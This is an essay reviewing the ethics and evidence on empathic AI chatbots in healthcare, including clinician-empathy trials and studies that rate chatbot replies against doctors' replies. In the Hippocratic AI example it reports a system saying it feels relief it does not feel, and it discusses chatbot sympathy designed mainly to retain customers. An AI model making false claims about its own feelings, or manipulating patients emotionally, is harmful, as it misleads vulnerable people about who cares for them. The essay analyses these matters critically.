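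The prediction may be right for some benefits and wrong for others. Trust seems the most likely to need a person, because a patient can hardly be reassured by a listener's worry if he knows that nobody is worried about him. For disclosure, however, *In praise of empathic AI* cites research in which people told virtual agents more than they told other people, because they were less afraid of being judged. Some patients may stay silent until they sense that a listener cares, while others may stay silent because the listener is a person who might think less of them. A clear explanation and company may each help patients cope.

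### Whether telling the patient removes the deception

The charge that machines deceive people by simulating empathy is older than language models. Sherry Turkle, who has long studied how people relate to computers, strongly opposes machines that feign emotion, as *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) reports. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a softer position, that a system that pretends to care is deceptive and therefore problematic unless the benefits outweigh the deception. Montemayor and colleagues go further than Turkle and call simulated empathy the opposite of empathy, because it triggers social responses in the patient when no living being is attuned to him.

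Telling patients that they are talking to AI does not stop it from making false statements about its feelings. In *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, the philosopher Karola Kreitmair (2025) transcribed a demonstration by the company Hippocratic AI. A system named Linda telephones Albert, an actor playing a 74-year-old who has just left hospital after treatment for heart failure. Linda is introduced in the first few lines as his "AI chronic care manager", so Albert knows that he is talking to software. The next lines include "I'm relieved you're back home", and a caption on the screen reads "Expresses empathy", but the software feels no relief.

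Developers could remove that falsehood by changing the wording. "It must be good to be home" expresses warmth without claiming that anyone feels it. A patient might still feel comforted, though Montemayor and colleagues would object that no one feels the warmth expressed. But people who cry over a character in a novel have not been fooled, and a patient who knows that a machine wrote the sentence can take comfort from it without being fooled either. The comparison fails once the patient relies on the machine as he would on a friend, because he may then expect it to notice if he stops eating, which no reader expects of a fictional character.

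Disclosure also fails to protect some patients. Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, propose labels, like those on food, that list the empathic abilities a system has and lacks. They admit that a patient with dementia may not understand such a label and may make sacrifices for a machine as if it were a friend. Other people will understand the label but use the system because they have nothing better, and perhaps end up feeling even less deserving of human company. A patient may also know that he is talking to AI without knowing that its makers designed its sympathy mainly to keep him as a customer.

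Montemayor and colleagues concede that competent patients who understand what they are using may ethically use an AI that comments on their feelings, as a kind of "smart journal". They doubt that it would bring the benefits of human empathy, though they say this needs research, and they object to calling it empathy. Their claim that empathic AI is either impossible or unethical therefore doesn't rule out an honest system that helps patients reflect on their fears, provided that nobody sells it as empathy.

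Their worry about lowered expectations applies even when patients know they are talking to software, because it does not depend on anyone being fooled. Health systems are short of money. If managers can call software empathic, they can cut the hours that nurses spend with patients and claim that nothing is lost. Patients may then stop expecting a human being to respond when they suffer. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) describes a similar change, in which patients and professionals come to see empathy as a technical performance and value human presence differently.

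*In praise of empathic AI* raises almost the opposite worry, that people who get used to tireless sympathy from machines will find human sympathy grudging. Patients would then ask too much of clinicians, rather than too little as in the first worry, but either could lead people to turn to machines instead. Neither paper offers measurements. Even if the prediction is right, it is mainly a reason to watch what hospitals do with their staff, and it gives a driver awake with worry at three in the morning little reason to avoid the chatbot.

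### Recognition

Kreitmair's own argument avoids the weak second step because it does not depend on empathy producing any benefit. She thinks good clinical encounters require recognition, which is more basic than empathy and involves two people treating each other as persons whose reasons count. The idea comes from Hegel's story of a lord and his bondsman. The lord demands recognition from the bondsman but regards him as a thing, so the recognition he gets is worthless to him. Recognition must be free as well as mutual. Kreitmair says that if I dangle you from a skyscraper until you call me your equal, your words are not recognition.

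Her medical example is Mrs Miller, a 63-year-old with chest pains and fainting spells who may have a narrowed heart valve. Mrs Miller wants to put off a test because she is about to fly to California, where her son has a new baby. His father died three years ago and she is the only family he has left. Her cardiologist, Dr Baker, listens but advises against waiting. Dr Baker has still recognised Mrs Miller by treating her son as a reason to weigh in the decision.

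A chatbot can produce Dr Baker's words, but Kreitmair argues that it fails three conditions for recognition:

- It does not choose to engage with the patient, since its makers trained it to be pleasant.
- It is not conscious. Recognition requires taking another's perspective, which requires imagination, and a being that could never imagine consciously could not imagine at all.
- It makes no moral claims on the patient. Someone who shouts insults at Linda wrongs nobody.

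Kreitmair calls what remains "as-if recognition". She thinks patients are justified in expecting real recognition, because shared decision-making and respect for autonomy presuppose it. She adds that developers evidently know this, since they programmed Linda to ask about Albert's dog. She concludes that most encounters between patients and chatbots are inadequate, even when the patient follows the treatment and discloses everything.

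The condition about consciousness matters more to this argument than it did to Montemayor and colleagues'. Kreitmair acknowledges that some philosophers think AI may be or become conscious, but she finds this implausible for any chatbot now in use. The requirement that recognition be mutual raises a problem even when both parties are human. A patient with advanced dementia may be unable to recognise anyone, and Kreitmair accepts that recognition then does not seem essential to good care. Many nurses would say they owe recognition to such patients most of all. She mentions a looser account by the philosopher Arto Laitinen, in which one side can give "adequate regard" to a being that cannot return it. On that account, clinicians could still give these patients what they owe them. Kreitmair doubts that chatbots could give even this kind of regard.

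Suppose the driver has stopped taking his tablets and drinks most evenings. He is ashamed, and he tells a chatbot because it cannot think badly of him. Kreitmair discusses patients who prefer chatbots for this reason. She says part of the value of counselling is that the counsellor accepts the patient, and that a chatbot cannot do this because only someone who could have disapproved of him can accept him. She thinks anyone who believes a chatbot could replace a person in every clinical encounter is in what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, knowingly deceiving himself that an object can do what only a free being can.

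She seems to be right about acceptance. But that night the driver may instead want to know whether it is dangerous to stop the tablets suddenly, or to put the problem into words once before telling his doctor. If he expects only that, he isn't deceiving himself. Kreitmair would allow him a chatbot for factual questions if its makers removed the name, the face and the friendly chat, and if it only supplemented his clinicians. Her argument gives him a good reason to seek more than a chatbot, but it doesn't show that he was wrong to start with one. Halpern also notes that patients do not always want warmth. A reserved teenage boy talking about sex or drugs may trust a doctor more if she shows little emotion.

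Suppose instead that he tells a doctor at the end of a twelve-hour shift. She says, "That must be really hard," while looking for the next patient's notes. She is conscious, she could choose to engage, and he would wrong her by shouting insults at her. She meets every condition for being able to recognise him but has not done so, so this encounter is also inadequate by Kreitmair's standard.

Lantos insists that the two cases still differ. A doctor who could be moved but stays detached is failing, whereas an AI system has nothing at stake, even if both say the same words in a single encounter. The difference matters most afterwards, because the driver can tell the doctor that she is not listening, and she can feel ashamed and start again. If he says nothing, he goes home with little that a chatbot could not have given him. Kreitmair's argument therefore supports giving doctors time as much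 as it opposes chatbots. She says that staff shortages do not oblige health systems to offer inadequate encounters, but her paper does not address how to solve the shortages. Without a solution, the rest of her argument cannot help a patient who is unable to get an appointment.

### The case for artificial expressions of empathy

*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and two colleagues, sets aside whether AI can empathise and considers how its expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them. The four had previously disagreed about the value of human empathy, and one of them, Paul Bloom, is well known for opposing it as a moral guide. But they agree that human welfare could improve if AI helps more people feel heard and cared for.

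Their case depends partly on how poorly people often empathise. Empathy is tiring, so people avoid it, especially with strangers. They will bend rules of fairness for someone whose suffering has moved them, and they favour their own ethnic or religious group. Stefanello cites brain research in which Chinese and Caucasian participants watched faces undergoing painful stimulation. A region involved in responding to pain was less active when the face belonged to the other group. A doctor who finds it hard to identify with a patient may therefore feel less of the resonance that Montemayor and colleagues consider essential. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) restates the hope that AI could offer support where human empathy is scarce and take over some emotionally taxing work.

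When Inzlicht and colleagues gave ChatGPT prompts modelled on classic experiments, its expressions of empathy did not decline, and it treated strangers and different groups alike. This informal testing of a 2023 system cannot establish that language models treat all patients impartially. Their evidence about how recipients feel is more relevant. In one study, people who disclosed something personal to a chatbot felt as good afterwards as those who did so to another person. Some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, feel deep affection for it.

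Inzlicht and colleagues also acknowledge risks. They call it dishonest and manipulative to deploy such systems without telling users. They suspect that people feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort specifically for them, which an effortless and impartial system cannot do. People who let AI express concern for them might lose the ability to do it themselves, as drivers who rely on satellite navigation may forget how to find their way. Unlimited sympathy could also encourage people to keep harming themselves or others. A good friend sometimes withholds comfort, and Inzlicht and colleagues do not know whether AI has the moral discernment to do so.

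Another defence starts from what doctors already do. *Clinical empathy as emotional labor in the patient-physician relationship* (2005), by the physician Eric Larson and the management researcher Xin Yao, describes empathy as emotional labour, which means managing the feelings one has and shows as part of a job. Researchers had already applied the term to flight attendants and bill collectors. A doctor can do this labour through deep acting, using imagination and memories of her own emotions to bring about real empathy, much as a method actor does, or through surface acting, showing empathy she does not feel. Larson and Yao preferred deep acting but accepted surface acting when a doctor cannot understand the patient at that moment. In a University of Washington release, *Acting techniques may help doctors empathize with their patients* (2005), they say health professionals should show empathy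 "even when it's hard to do so".

Small gestures can strongly affect how patients see a doctor. In HealthDay's *And the Oscar Goes to . . . Doc Brown?*, Larson recalls the most popular obstetrician in his hometown, who sat down and lit a cigarette at every visit. His patients believed he had spent a lot of time with them, though he had not.

If medicine accepts surface acting, it is hard to condemn a chatbot merely for expressing what it does not feel. Montemayor and colleagues call simulated empathy manipulative because nobody is in tune with the patient, but that is also true of surface acting. Critics of surface acting can condemn both the acting and the chatbot. Stefanello thinks "fake empathy" teaches a doctor nothing about the patient and destroys trust if the patient notices it. *Being kind in unkind spaces*, a study of empathy training, describes medical students who complain about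 stock phrases and staged encounters, and reports a dispute over whether acting empathic leads to real empathy.

Larson and Yao's preference for deep acting suggests a better reply. They accept surface acting because a doctor who cannot feel empathy still wants to help, and because she may move on to deep acting. The nursing students interviewed for *Emotional Labour Behaviour of Nursing Students* associated deep acting with more empathy and less emotional tiredness than surface acting. A language model cannot move on to deep acting. But a doctor's energy for emotional labour is finite, as *The influence of personal and environmental factors on professionalism in medical education* notes in discussing Larson and Yao's model. An exhausted doctor may be capable only of surface acting.

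### Different uses need different kinds of empathy

Schaich Borg and Read think much of this dispute comes from asking whether AI is empathic in general. They break empathy into 17 more specific requirements, such as knowing what a person believes, being accurate about it, feeling something in response, and communicating it. Then they ask which requirements each medical use needs. The table applies their three uses to the driver.

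| Use | What it might do for the driver | What it needs | Whether it needs real feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answerer | Explain his blood test | A rough idea of how he feels, and words that make him willing to ask again | No |
| Care assistant | Remind him about his tablets and encourage him | A more detailed and accurate picture of his beliefs and feelings, and sometimes of what he can see and hear | No, though imitating them might comfort him or annoy him |
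| Care provider | Support him through years of illness | All of this, and motivation that comes from concern for him | Yes, if he must feel truly cared for without being misled |

Schaich Borg and Read take the "yes" in the last row largely from Montemayor and colleagues and others with similar views, so it is not an independent finding. They also say it is reasonable to question whether patients need to feel cared for to get the medical benefits. But the table does narrow the dispute. Even if Montemayor and colleagues are right about care providers, it does not follow that a system that explains blood tests must feel anything. In practice, though, the uses overlap. The driver may ask what his result means and mention his father's leg in the same message, and a system built for the first row would then have to handle a task from the third.

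Some clinicians would divide the work differently. *Balancing Efficiency and Empathy* (2025) reports what emergency department staff thought about using AI to support conversations with seriously ill patients. They wanted it to summarise records and write notes so that they would have the time and clarity to empathise themselves, and they did not want it to perform empathy. This arrangement answers Kreitmair's concerns about recognition if clinicians keep the time it saves. Robert Sparrow and Joshua Hatherley, quoted in *The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning*, expect that health systems, especially those run for profit, will use that time to see more patients.

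### Whether diagnosis needs empathy too

*The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning*, a paper forthcoming in the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*, challenges the first row of the table. It argues that a system with no interests of its own will give worse diagnoses and treatment advice, even if nobody asks it for comfort. It follows Immanuel Kant in treating sympathy as a source of knowledge. We learn what matters to another person, and how much, by imagining his point of view. Doctors can do this because they have been afraid, confused and hopeful themselves. An AI system has not, so it may misinterpret a patient's interests even when they are described to it.

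The paper identifies two stages at which this could do harm. In abduction, a doctor decides which illnesses could explain the symptoms and deserve consideration. In prioritisation, she decides which to investigate or treat first. Both involve inductive risk, the risk of harm from acting on a conclusion that turns out to be false. A simple model shows where the patient's interests come in. Let p be the probability that he has an illness, M the harm of leaving it untreated if he has it, and U the harm of treating him if he does not. Treatment is the better bet when

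p × M > (1 − p) × U, or equivalently p > U/(U + M)

If missing the illness (M) would be nine times as bad as treating it needlessly (U), the doctor should treat whenever the probability of illness (p) is above 10%. But if the driver would lose his job because the medicine causes drowsiness, needless treatment could be as bad for him as a missed illness, which would raise the threshold to 50%. According to the paper, AI may estimate p well, but it can't judge M and U for a particular person or realise that it needs to ask about them.

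The argument's best example is an algorithm that predicts which cancer patients will die soon after starting chemotherapy. A prediction of survival can't settle whether treatment is worth the risk. A patient who would probably die within six months without it might accept a high predicted risk of early death for a small chance of living much longer, even though that risk looks like a reason to withhold treatment.

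This shows that good advice depends on what patients value, but not that an adviser must have felt something similar. Doctors often advise people whose experience they do not share, and they find out what matters by asking. The paper's evidence that AI cannot interpret the answers is weak. It relies heavily on a 2022 prototype that gave ethical advice based on 20 fixed parameters and that critics thought would not work outside its training setting. The paper also cites IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in images of the retina. US regulators cleared IDx-DR only for that disease, in people already diagnosed with diabetes, and doctors must review its results. The paper regards such limits as permanent consequences of a lack of empathy, but a simpler explanation is that IDx-DR's developers built it to detect one disease.

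The paper says it has not proved that empathy is the only way to gain this understanding. It still recommends that doctors supervise AI closely and use it only to check for single conditions they already suspect, and it advises against apps that diagnose patients directly. Those recommendations need evidence that systems without feelings weigh patients' interests badly. Researchers could look for it by having doctors and language models question and advise the same patients, then asking the patients whose advice took account of what they cared about. If a model asks the driver about his work and recommends the tablet that won't make him drowsy, it has taken his interests into account without having felt the fear of losing a job.

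## Studies of whether clinicians' empathy improves patients' health

Defenders of clinical empathy say it helps patients disclose more, follow treatment more closely and cope better. If they are right, patients of empathic clinicians should end up healthier, and a system without empathy would have to make up the difference in some other way. Patients who rate their doctors as more empathic do report better health, but in trials that trained some clinicians in empathy and not others, the training improved patients' health only slightly or not at all.

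### Patients who rate their doctors highly report better health

Researchers often assess empathy with the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure. Patients rate a clinician from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on ten items, such as really listening and making a plan of action, so totals run from 10 to 50.

Licciardone, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes*, followed 1,470 American adults with chronic low back pain for 12 months. The patients rated their physicians' empathy at the start and reported on their own health every three months. The researchers classed 1,133 patients as having a "very empathic" physician (a score of 30 or more) and 337 as having a "slightly empathic" one. After adjustment for factors including age, education, smoking, other illnesses and treatments, pain averaged 6.3 out of 10 for patients of very empathic physicians and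 6.7 for the others. Disability averaged 14.9 out of 24 for the first group and 16.8 for the second. Patients of very empathic physicians also reported less anxiety, depression and fatigue, and better sleep.

These differences are consistent but small. The standardised mean difference was 0.21 for pain and 0.30 for disability. A randomly chosen patient of a very empathic physician therefore had about a 56% chance of reporting less pain than a randomly chosen patient of a slightly empathic one, and about a 58% chance of reporting less disability.

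Licciardone and colleagues also report that empathy was more strongly associated with good outcomes than opioids, spinal surgery or non-drug treatments were. This doesn't show that empathy works better than these treatments. Patients who took opioids reported more pain than those who did not, presumably because doctors prescribe opioids to people in severe pain. Pain may also lead some patients to give their doctors low marks for empathy.

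A survey of Scottish general practice found much larger associations. Sweeney, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations*, analysed replies from 1,023 patients, 369 of whom had spoken to their GP by telephone and 654 face to face. They divided the patients into thirds by CARE score and looked at patient enablement, which is how far a consultation leaves a patient better able to understand and cope with an illness. By telephone, the odds of high enablement were 6.4 times as great in the top third as in the bottom third. Face to face they were 6.2 times as great. If 20% of patients in the bottom third felt enabled, an odds ratio of 6.4 would mean that about 62% of those in the top third did. A standard approximation converts an odds ratio (OR) to a standardised mean difference:

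d ≈ ln(OR) × √3/π

For an odds ratio of 6.4 this gives a d of about 1.0, several times the differences in the back pain study.

The telephone result is relevant to chatbots because it suggests that patients can judge a clinician's empathy without seeing a face. But they may find parts of it harder to judge by telephone, where 14% of patients marked the item about really listening as not applicable, compared with under 1% face to face.

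### Doing well may raise the rating

Suppose the driver's blood sugar falls quickly on his first tablets. Relieved, he gives his doctor top marks on a questionnaire about whether she listened to him. Another of her patients spends a month vomiting on the same tablets and gives her a lower score. The doctor listened equally well to both, but a researcher who compares their answers will find that the patient who rated her as more empathic is healthier. This is reverse causation, because the patients' health affected their ratings of the doctor's empathy.

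Reverse causation can occur even if the ratings are accurate. A doctor may find it easier to be warm with a patient who is getting better than with one whose pain doesn't respond to treatment. The difference in the patients' health then causes the difference in her empathy.

A patient's general outlook can also link the two answers. A cheerful person may be generous about both the doctor and the pain. Suppose outlook has a correlation of a with the empathy rating and b with reported health, and nothing else connects them. The correlation between empathy and health is then

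r = a × b

If a and b are both 0.4, r is 0.16, although empathy has done nothing.

*Trust in the health care professional and health outcome* (Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues, 2017) pooled 47 studies of patients' trust in their clinicians, which is closely related to perceived empathy. Trust had a correlation of 0.57 with satisfaction, 0.18 with quality of life, 0.14 with health behaviours such as taking medication, and 0.13 with symptoms. With objective measures, such as blood pressure or blood sugar, the correlation was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation with health behaviours modestly supports the claim that trusting patients follow treatment more closely. Overall, the correlation is weaker for outcomes that depend less on the patient's opinion. This could be because patients who like their clinicians give better answers throughout, or because trust makes pain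 easier to bear without changing blood pressure.

Sweeney and colleagues' survey is particularly open to these problems. Only 17% of the patients who received it replied, and they rated their doctor's empathy and their own enablement in the same questionnaire, some of them weeks after the consultation. The two scales also overlap. One CARE item concerns whether the doctor helped the patient to take control, and enablement includes feeling able to help oneself. This overlap may account for part of the odds ratio.

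Licciardone and colleagues took their empathy ratings at the start of the year, but about two-thirds of their patients had already had back pain for more than five years, and long-standing pain could have lowered the ratings. The researchers concede this, but say they did not adjust for initial pain because doing so would have erased any benefit that empathic physicians had already produced. That is reasonable, but the results could still mean either that physicians' empathy reduced pain or that pain lowered the ratings. If empathic physicians were steadily relieving more pain, the gap between the two groups should also have widened over the year. It did not widen significantly, though the researchers had not designed the study to detect such a change.

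Other associations have similar weaknesses. *Shared decision making*, a review about asthma care, describes a 2009 study in which patients who gave their clinicians top CARE scores had milder and shorter colds, but people whose colds are already clearing up may rate their doctors more generously. Howick, Mittoo and colleagues (2020), in *A price tag on clinical empathy?*, cite observational research that links empathic care to lower mortality. A patient's good mood when filling in a form cannot prolong their life, but patients who were already sicker may have found their doctors less helpful.

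### Trials that change how clinicians behave

Random assignment rules out reverse causation, because patients' health cannot affect which clinicians receive training. In *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes*, Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2014) pooled 13 randomised trials in which researchers changed how clinicians interacted with patients. They included only trials that measured health, either objectively or with a validated questionnaire about something like pain, and did not count satisfaction as a measure of health.

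The pooled effect was statistically significant (d = 0.11). With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen patient in the intervention group had about a 53% chance of doing better than a randomly chosen patient in the comparison group (Φ(0.11/√2) ≈ 0.53).

Even that small benefit may not be due to empathy. In eight of the 13 trials, the intervention included something besides the change in the relationship, such as leaflets encouraging healthy behaviour, coaching for patients before their visits, or monthly performance reports for physicians. If patients lose weight in a trial that used leaflets, the leaflets may be the reason. The other five trials changed only the relationship. Of all 13, six taught communication skills, three used motivational interviewing (helping patients find their own reasons to change), and only one tested "empathic care" as such. Research on back pain has the same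 problem. In *Impact of contextual factors on patient outcomes following conservative low back pain*, only two of eight studies examined the relationship alone.

The comparison groups also differed. In most of Kelley and colleagues' trials, these groups received usual care. But in one trial the researchers asked the comparison group's clinicians to be less empathic and talk as little as possible, and in another they asked them to be controlling. The difference between groups in those two trials reflects the harm from a bad manner as much as the benefit of empathy.

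Kelley and colleagues argue that small effects can matter, noting that aspirin's effect on heart attacks over five years is only d = 0.06. They are right that 0.11 shouldn't be dismissed because it looks small, but the value of an effect also depends on what it changes, and preventing a few heart attacks matters more than slightly reducing average pain. They also think their figure may be too low, because most of the trials were not primarily about the clinician-patient relationship, and some may have forced clinicians into a style that did not suit every patient.

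An update in 2026 covered 28 trials and 18,046 patients and again found a small benefit. John Kelley suggests in *Strong Doctor-Patient Relationships Improve Health Outcomes* (2026), a report from Endicott College, where he teaches, that modest benefits for single disorders could accumulate over a lifetime. That is possible, but it is an extrapolation from the trials. Serna-Menor, Hervás-Pérez and colleagues (2026) summarize the evidence more cautiously in *Educational and Professional Development Interventions to Strengthen Empathy, Compassion, and Relational Care*, reporting small effects, low certainty and substantial differences between studies.

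A 2018 meta-analysis led by Jeremy Howick came closer to isolating empathy. According to *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations*, it included seven randomised trials that compared patients of clinicians trained to be more empathic with patients of untrained clinicians. The standardised mean difference was −0.18 (negative means fewer symptoms), with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of −0.32 to −0.03. This corresponds to about a 55% chance that a patient of a trained clinician does better than a patient of an untrained one. Three trials concerned chronic pain, and the others concerned anxiety, distress in cancer, irritable bowel syndrome, and satisfaction after a primary care visit, which is not a health outcome. Licciardone and colleagues point out that the review has no measurements of empathy's effects beyond three weeks.

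A trial led by Ted Kaptchuk of Harvard, *Components of placebo effect* (2008), suggests that a clinician's manner can have a much larger effect. The researchers randomly assigned 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome to a waiting list, to placebo acupuncture from a practitioner who said very little, or to the same placebo from a warm and attentive practitioner. After three weeks, 28% of the patients on the waiting list reported adequate relief, compared with 44% of those with the quiet practitioner and 62% of those with the warm one. The 18-point difference between the two treated groups can't be due to acupuncture, since neither group received the real treatment.

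Warmth may not explain all of the patients' relief. The warm practitioners spent much longer with their patients at the first visit, and Kelley and colleagues excluded trials with unequal visit lengths. The patients also rated their own relief, and some may have overstated it to please a practitioner they liked. Even so, the practitioners were warm because the researchers had told them to be. This is some evidence against the view that only spontaneous empathy helps, though the warmth still came from a human being.

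### The Talking in Primary Care trial

Kaptchuk's practitioners worked under experimental conditions. In *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of communication skills e-learning for primary care practitioners*, Bishop, Becque and colleagues (2025) tested whether a short online course could improve patients' health in ordinary practice. They randomly assigned 53 general practices in England and Wales, with 233 practitioners, to take the course or carry on as usual. Assigning whole practices made it less likely that trained clinicians would pass on what they learned to colleagues in the comparison group.

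The course, called EMPathicO, taught clinical empathy and "realistic optimism", which means expressing justified confidence that a treatment will help. Practitioners spent an average of 81 minutes on it, and 111 of the 115 assigned to it completed all three modules. Bishop and colleagues followed 1,682 patients for six months. Of these, 806 had musculoskeletal pain, such as back or knee pain, and 876 had come for another reason. Until the trial ended, the researchers did not tell patients that some practitioners had taken a course, or tell practitioners which patients were taking part.

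The table gives the practitioners' confidence and the results for the patients in pain. The averages for pain and enablement are those at six months, while the differences cover the whole follow-up.

| Measure | Usual care | Trained | Adjusted difference (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners' confidence in conveying empathy after 8 weeks (0–10) | 6.9 | 7.8 | 0.78 (0.45 to 1.10) |
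| Patients' CARE rating (10–50) | 39.6 | 39.2 | −0.49 (−2.82 to 1.84) |
| Patients' satisfaction (1–7) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.004 (−0.20 to 0.21) |
| Pain (0–10) | 4.4 | 4.6 | 0.06 (−0.19 to 0.31) |
| Enablement (seven-point scale) | 4.5 | 4.7 | 0.17 (−0.05 to 0.40) |

The practitioners became more confident, and the difference remained after 34 weeks. But their patients did not have less pain, and any gain in enablement was too small to distinguish from chance. Enablement did not improve among the patients without musculoskeletal pain either.

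Patients of trained practitioners gave them no higher CARE ratings than other patients gave theirs. The trial is therefore good evidence that this course does not improve patients' health, but it does not show what would happen if patients did receive more empathy. If patients had noticed more empathy and their pain had stayed the same, the trial would be strong evidence that empathy does little for pain.

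Patients noticed no change, but Bishop and colleagues doubt that the practitioners ignored the course, because they described using its techniques. Practitioners in *Feasibility trial of a new digital training package* had done so too. But these are the practitioners' own accounts, and a practitioner who feels more empathic may not sound more empathic. An earlier course, from which EMPathicO took some of its content, raised patients' satisfaction. It had required practitioners to film their consultations and reflect on them. Bishop and colleagues dropped the filming requirement because it put practitioners off, and only three chose to record themselves. The filming may have been what changed practitioners' behaviour in the earlier course.

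The practitioners had also volunteered, so they may already have been good communicators. Their patients' CARE ratings were close to the average of 40.5 in an earlier review, which left room for improvement, but perhaps not much for practitioners who were already trying to communicate well. Patients may also have seen untrained colleagues later, since only 38% of eligible practitioners in a typical practice took part, but that would not explain why the ratings were no better in the first week. Bishop and colleagues are most intrigued by what patients told them about getting appointments and referrals. The struggle to be seen may have quickly undone any good a kind consultation did.

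Bishop and colleagues also estimate a 97% probability that the course is cost-effective for patients in pain. The course cost 42 pence per patient, and patients of trained practitioners had slightly lower health care costs and slightly better quality of life. Either difference could be due to chance, so the estimate is stronger evidence that the course is cheap than that it improves health.

Other research on training shows a similar gap between what clinicians feel and what patients notice. Serna-Menor and colleagues reviewed 33 studies and found that the most consistent improvements were in what clinicians reported about themselves, such as their confidence or compassion. Fewer studies asked patients or families, and those that did had more mixed results. HealthDay's *Practitioner Empathy Interventions Can Improve Patient Satisfaction* (2024) describes a review of 14 randomised trials in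 which empathy seemed to make patients more satisfied, but the reviewers couldn't say by how much because of poor reporting.

An older review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, covered 43 trials of training in patient-centred care. *Challenges of Research on Person-Centered Care in General Practice* summarises the results: the training improved consultations in 28 of the 35 studies that measured this, but improved health in only 12 of 26. These counts ignore the size of the effects, but they suggest that clinicians can learn to talk differently without making their patients healthier.

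### Why the associations are larger than the trial effects

Reverse causation and overlapping questions probably account for much of the gap between a d of 1.0 in a survey and 0.11 in trials. Some gap would remain even if every association were causal, because the size of the difference in empathy between groups varies across the studies. In Licciardone and colleagues' study, the two groups of physicians averaged 43.7 and 20.6 on the CARE measure, a difference of 23 points. Bishop and colleagues' results are compatible with a rise in CARE scores of at most about two points.

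The back pain study shows how little a two-point rise could achieve. Each extra point on the CARE measure went with 0.014 points less pain. Suppose that empathy caused all of this. Moving a physician from the lowest possible score, 10, to the highest, 50, would then reduce pain by

40 × 0.014 = 0.56 points

on a scale from 0 to 10. When they planned their trial, Bishop and colleagues took about one point as the smallest difference in pain that matters clinically. A course that raised CARE scores by two points would reduce pain by only 0.03 points, which a trial would need an enormous number of patients to detect. For pain, then, the cohort and the trial do not really conflict.

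Coldness may harm patients more than extra warmth helps them, in which case a course for volunteers who already score about 39 was unlikely to do much. Kaptchuk's trial, which found a large effect, included a practitioner who barely spoke. Licciardone and colleagues generally found larger differences when they lowered the cutoff to compare physicians who scored below 20 with all the rest, and they suggest training the least empathic tenth of physicians first. But the physicians with the lowest scores may also have the unhappiest patients, so reverse causation could produce the same pattern.

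### What this means for a machine that people rate as empathic

Readers often rate language models' replies as more empathic than doctors' replies, but the research on human clinicians gives no way to infer better health from such ratings. Even patients' ratings of their own doctors may partly reflect how well the patients are doing, and ratings by readers who are not the patient are less directly tied to the patient's health. If a model's advantage did translate fully into better health, the pooled trials suggest a benefit of roughly d = 0.1 to 0.2, which a missed diagnosis could easily outweigh for any one patient.

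The same trials also give little support to opponents of chatbots. If adding empathy to usual care hardly changes patients' health, opponents need separate evidence that removing it would do measurable harm. Kaptchuk's results with quiet practitioners suggest that it might, but a practitioner who won't talk has little in common with a chatbot that answers at length and asks how the patient is coping.

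It also matters which part of good communication helps. Kelley and colleagues distinguish emotional care, such as warmth and empathy, from cognitive care, such as gathering information, explaining and managing expectations. Most of their trials changed both at once, since clinicians who learn to ask open questions and stop interrupting tend to learn more from their patients and are also liked more. If the benefit comes from cognitive care, a model might provide it without feeling anything, and rating the model's empathy would not measure what helps patients. For example, the driver might gain more from being asked to explain in his own words how he will take his tablets than from hearing sympathy about his father.

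If the benefit comes from warmth, Kaptchuk's trial suggests that patients can benefit even when practitioners have been instructed to be warm. His patients, however, knew that a person was giving up time to sit with them.

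## Experiments in which people rate written replies

Much of the research on whether language models write as kindly as doctors copies the design of one early study, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). Ayers and colleagues drew 195 questions that physicians had answered in October 2022 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators check the credentials of those who say they are health professionals. In December, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, they entered each question in a fresh ChatGPT session and saved the reply. They removed phrases that would reveal the author, such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", and shuffled the order of the replies. For each question, three clinicians from a team of five chose the better reply and scored both from 1 to 5 for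 quality and for empathy or bedside manner.

The clinicians' average empathy score was 4 ("empathetic") or higher for 45.1% of the chatbot's replies and 4.6% of the physicians'. Across all replies, the averages were 3.65 for the chatbot and 2.15 for the physicians. The chatbot also scored higher on quality, averaging 4.13 to the physicians' 3.26, and the clinicians preferred its reply in 78.6% of their 585 evaluations.

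One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician wrote that it sounded as if the eye would be fine, advised flushing it, and gave the number for Poison Control. The chatbot's reply opened with "I'm sorry to hear that", described how to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes, listed symptoms that need urgent attention, and said that blindness was unlikely, but it didn't mention Poison Control. All three raters preferred the chatbot's reply, giving it an average empathy score of 4.67, compared with 2.33 for the physician's.

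### How large the difference is across studies

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 comparisons of this kind from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the human writers. The researchers could pool the results of a slightly different set of 13 studies, all of which used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The standardised mean difference was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), which means a randomly chosen chatbot reply had about a 73% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen human one.

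The average conceals enormous variation. The table gives seven of the pooled results, with the same conversion applied to each.

| Human writers | Model | d | Chance that a chatbot reply scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient relations officers answering complaints | GPT-4 | 2.08 | 93% |
| Physicians on Reddit (Ayers and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 | 91% |
| Nurses at an outpatient reception | GPT-3.5, with human supervision | 0.79 | 71% |
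| Clinicians and staff answering their own patients' messages | GPT-4 | 0.48 | 63% |
| Rheumatologists answering questions about lupus | GPT-4 | 0.23 | 56% |
| Neurologists answering questions about multiple sclerosis | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 | 54% |
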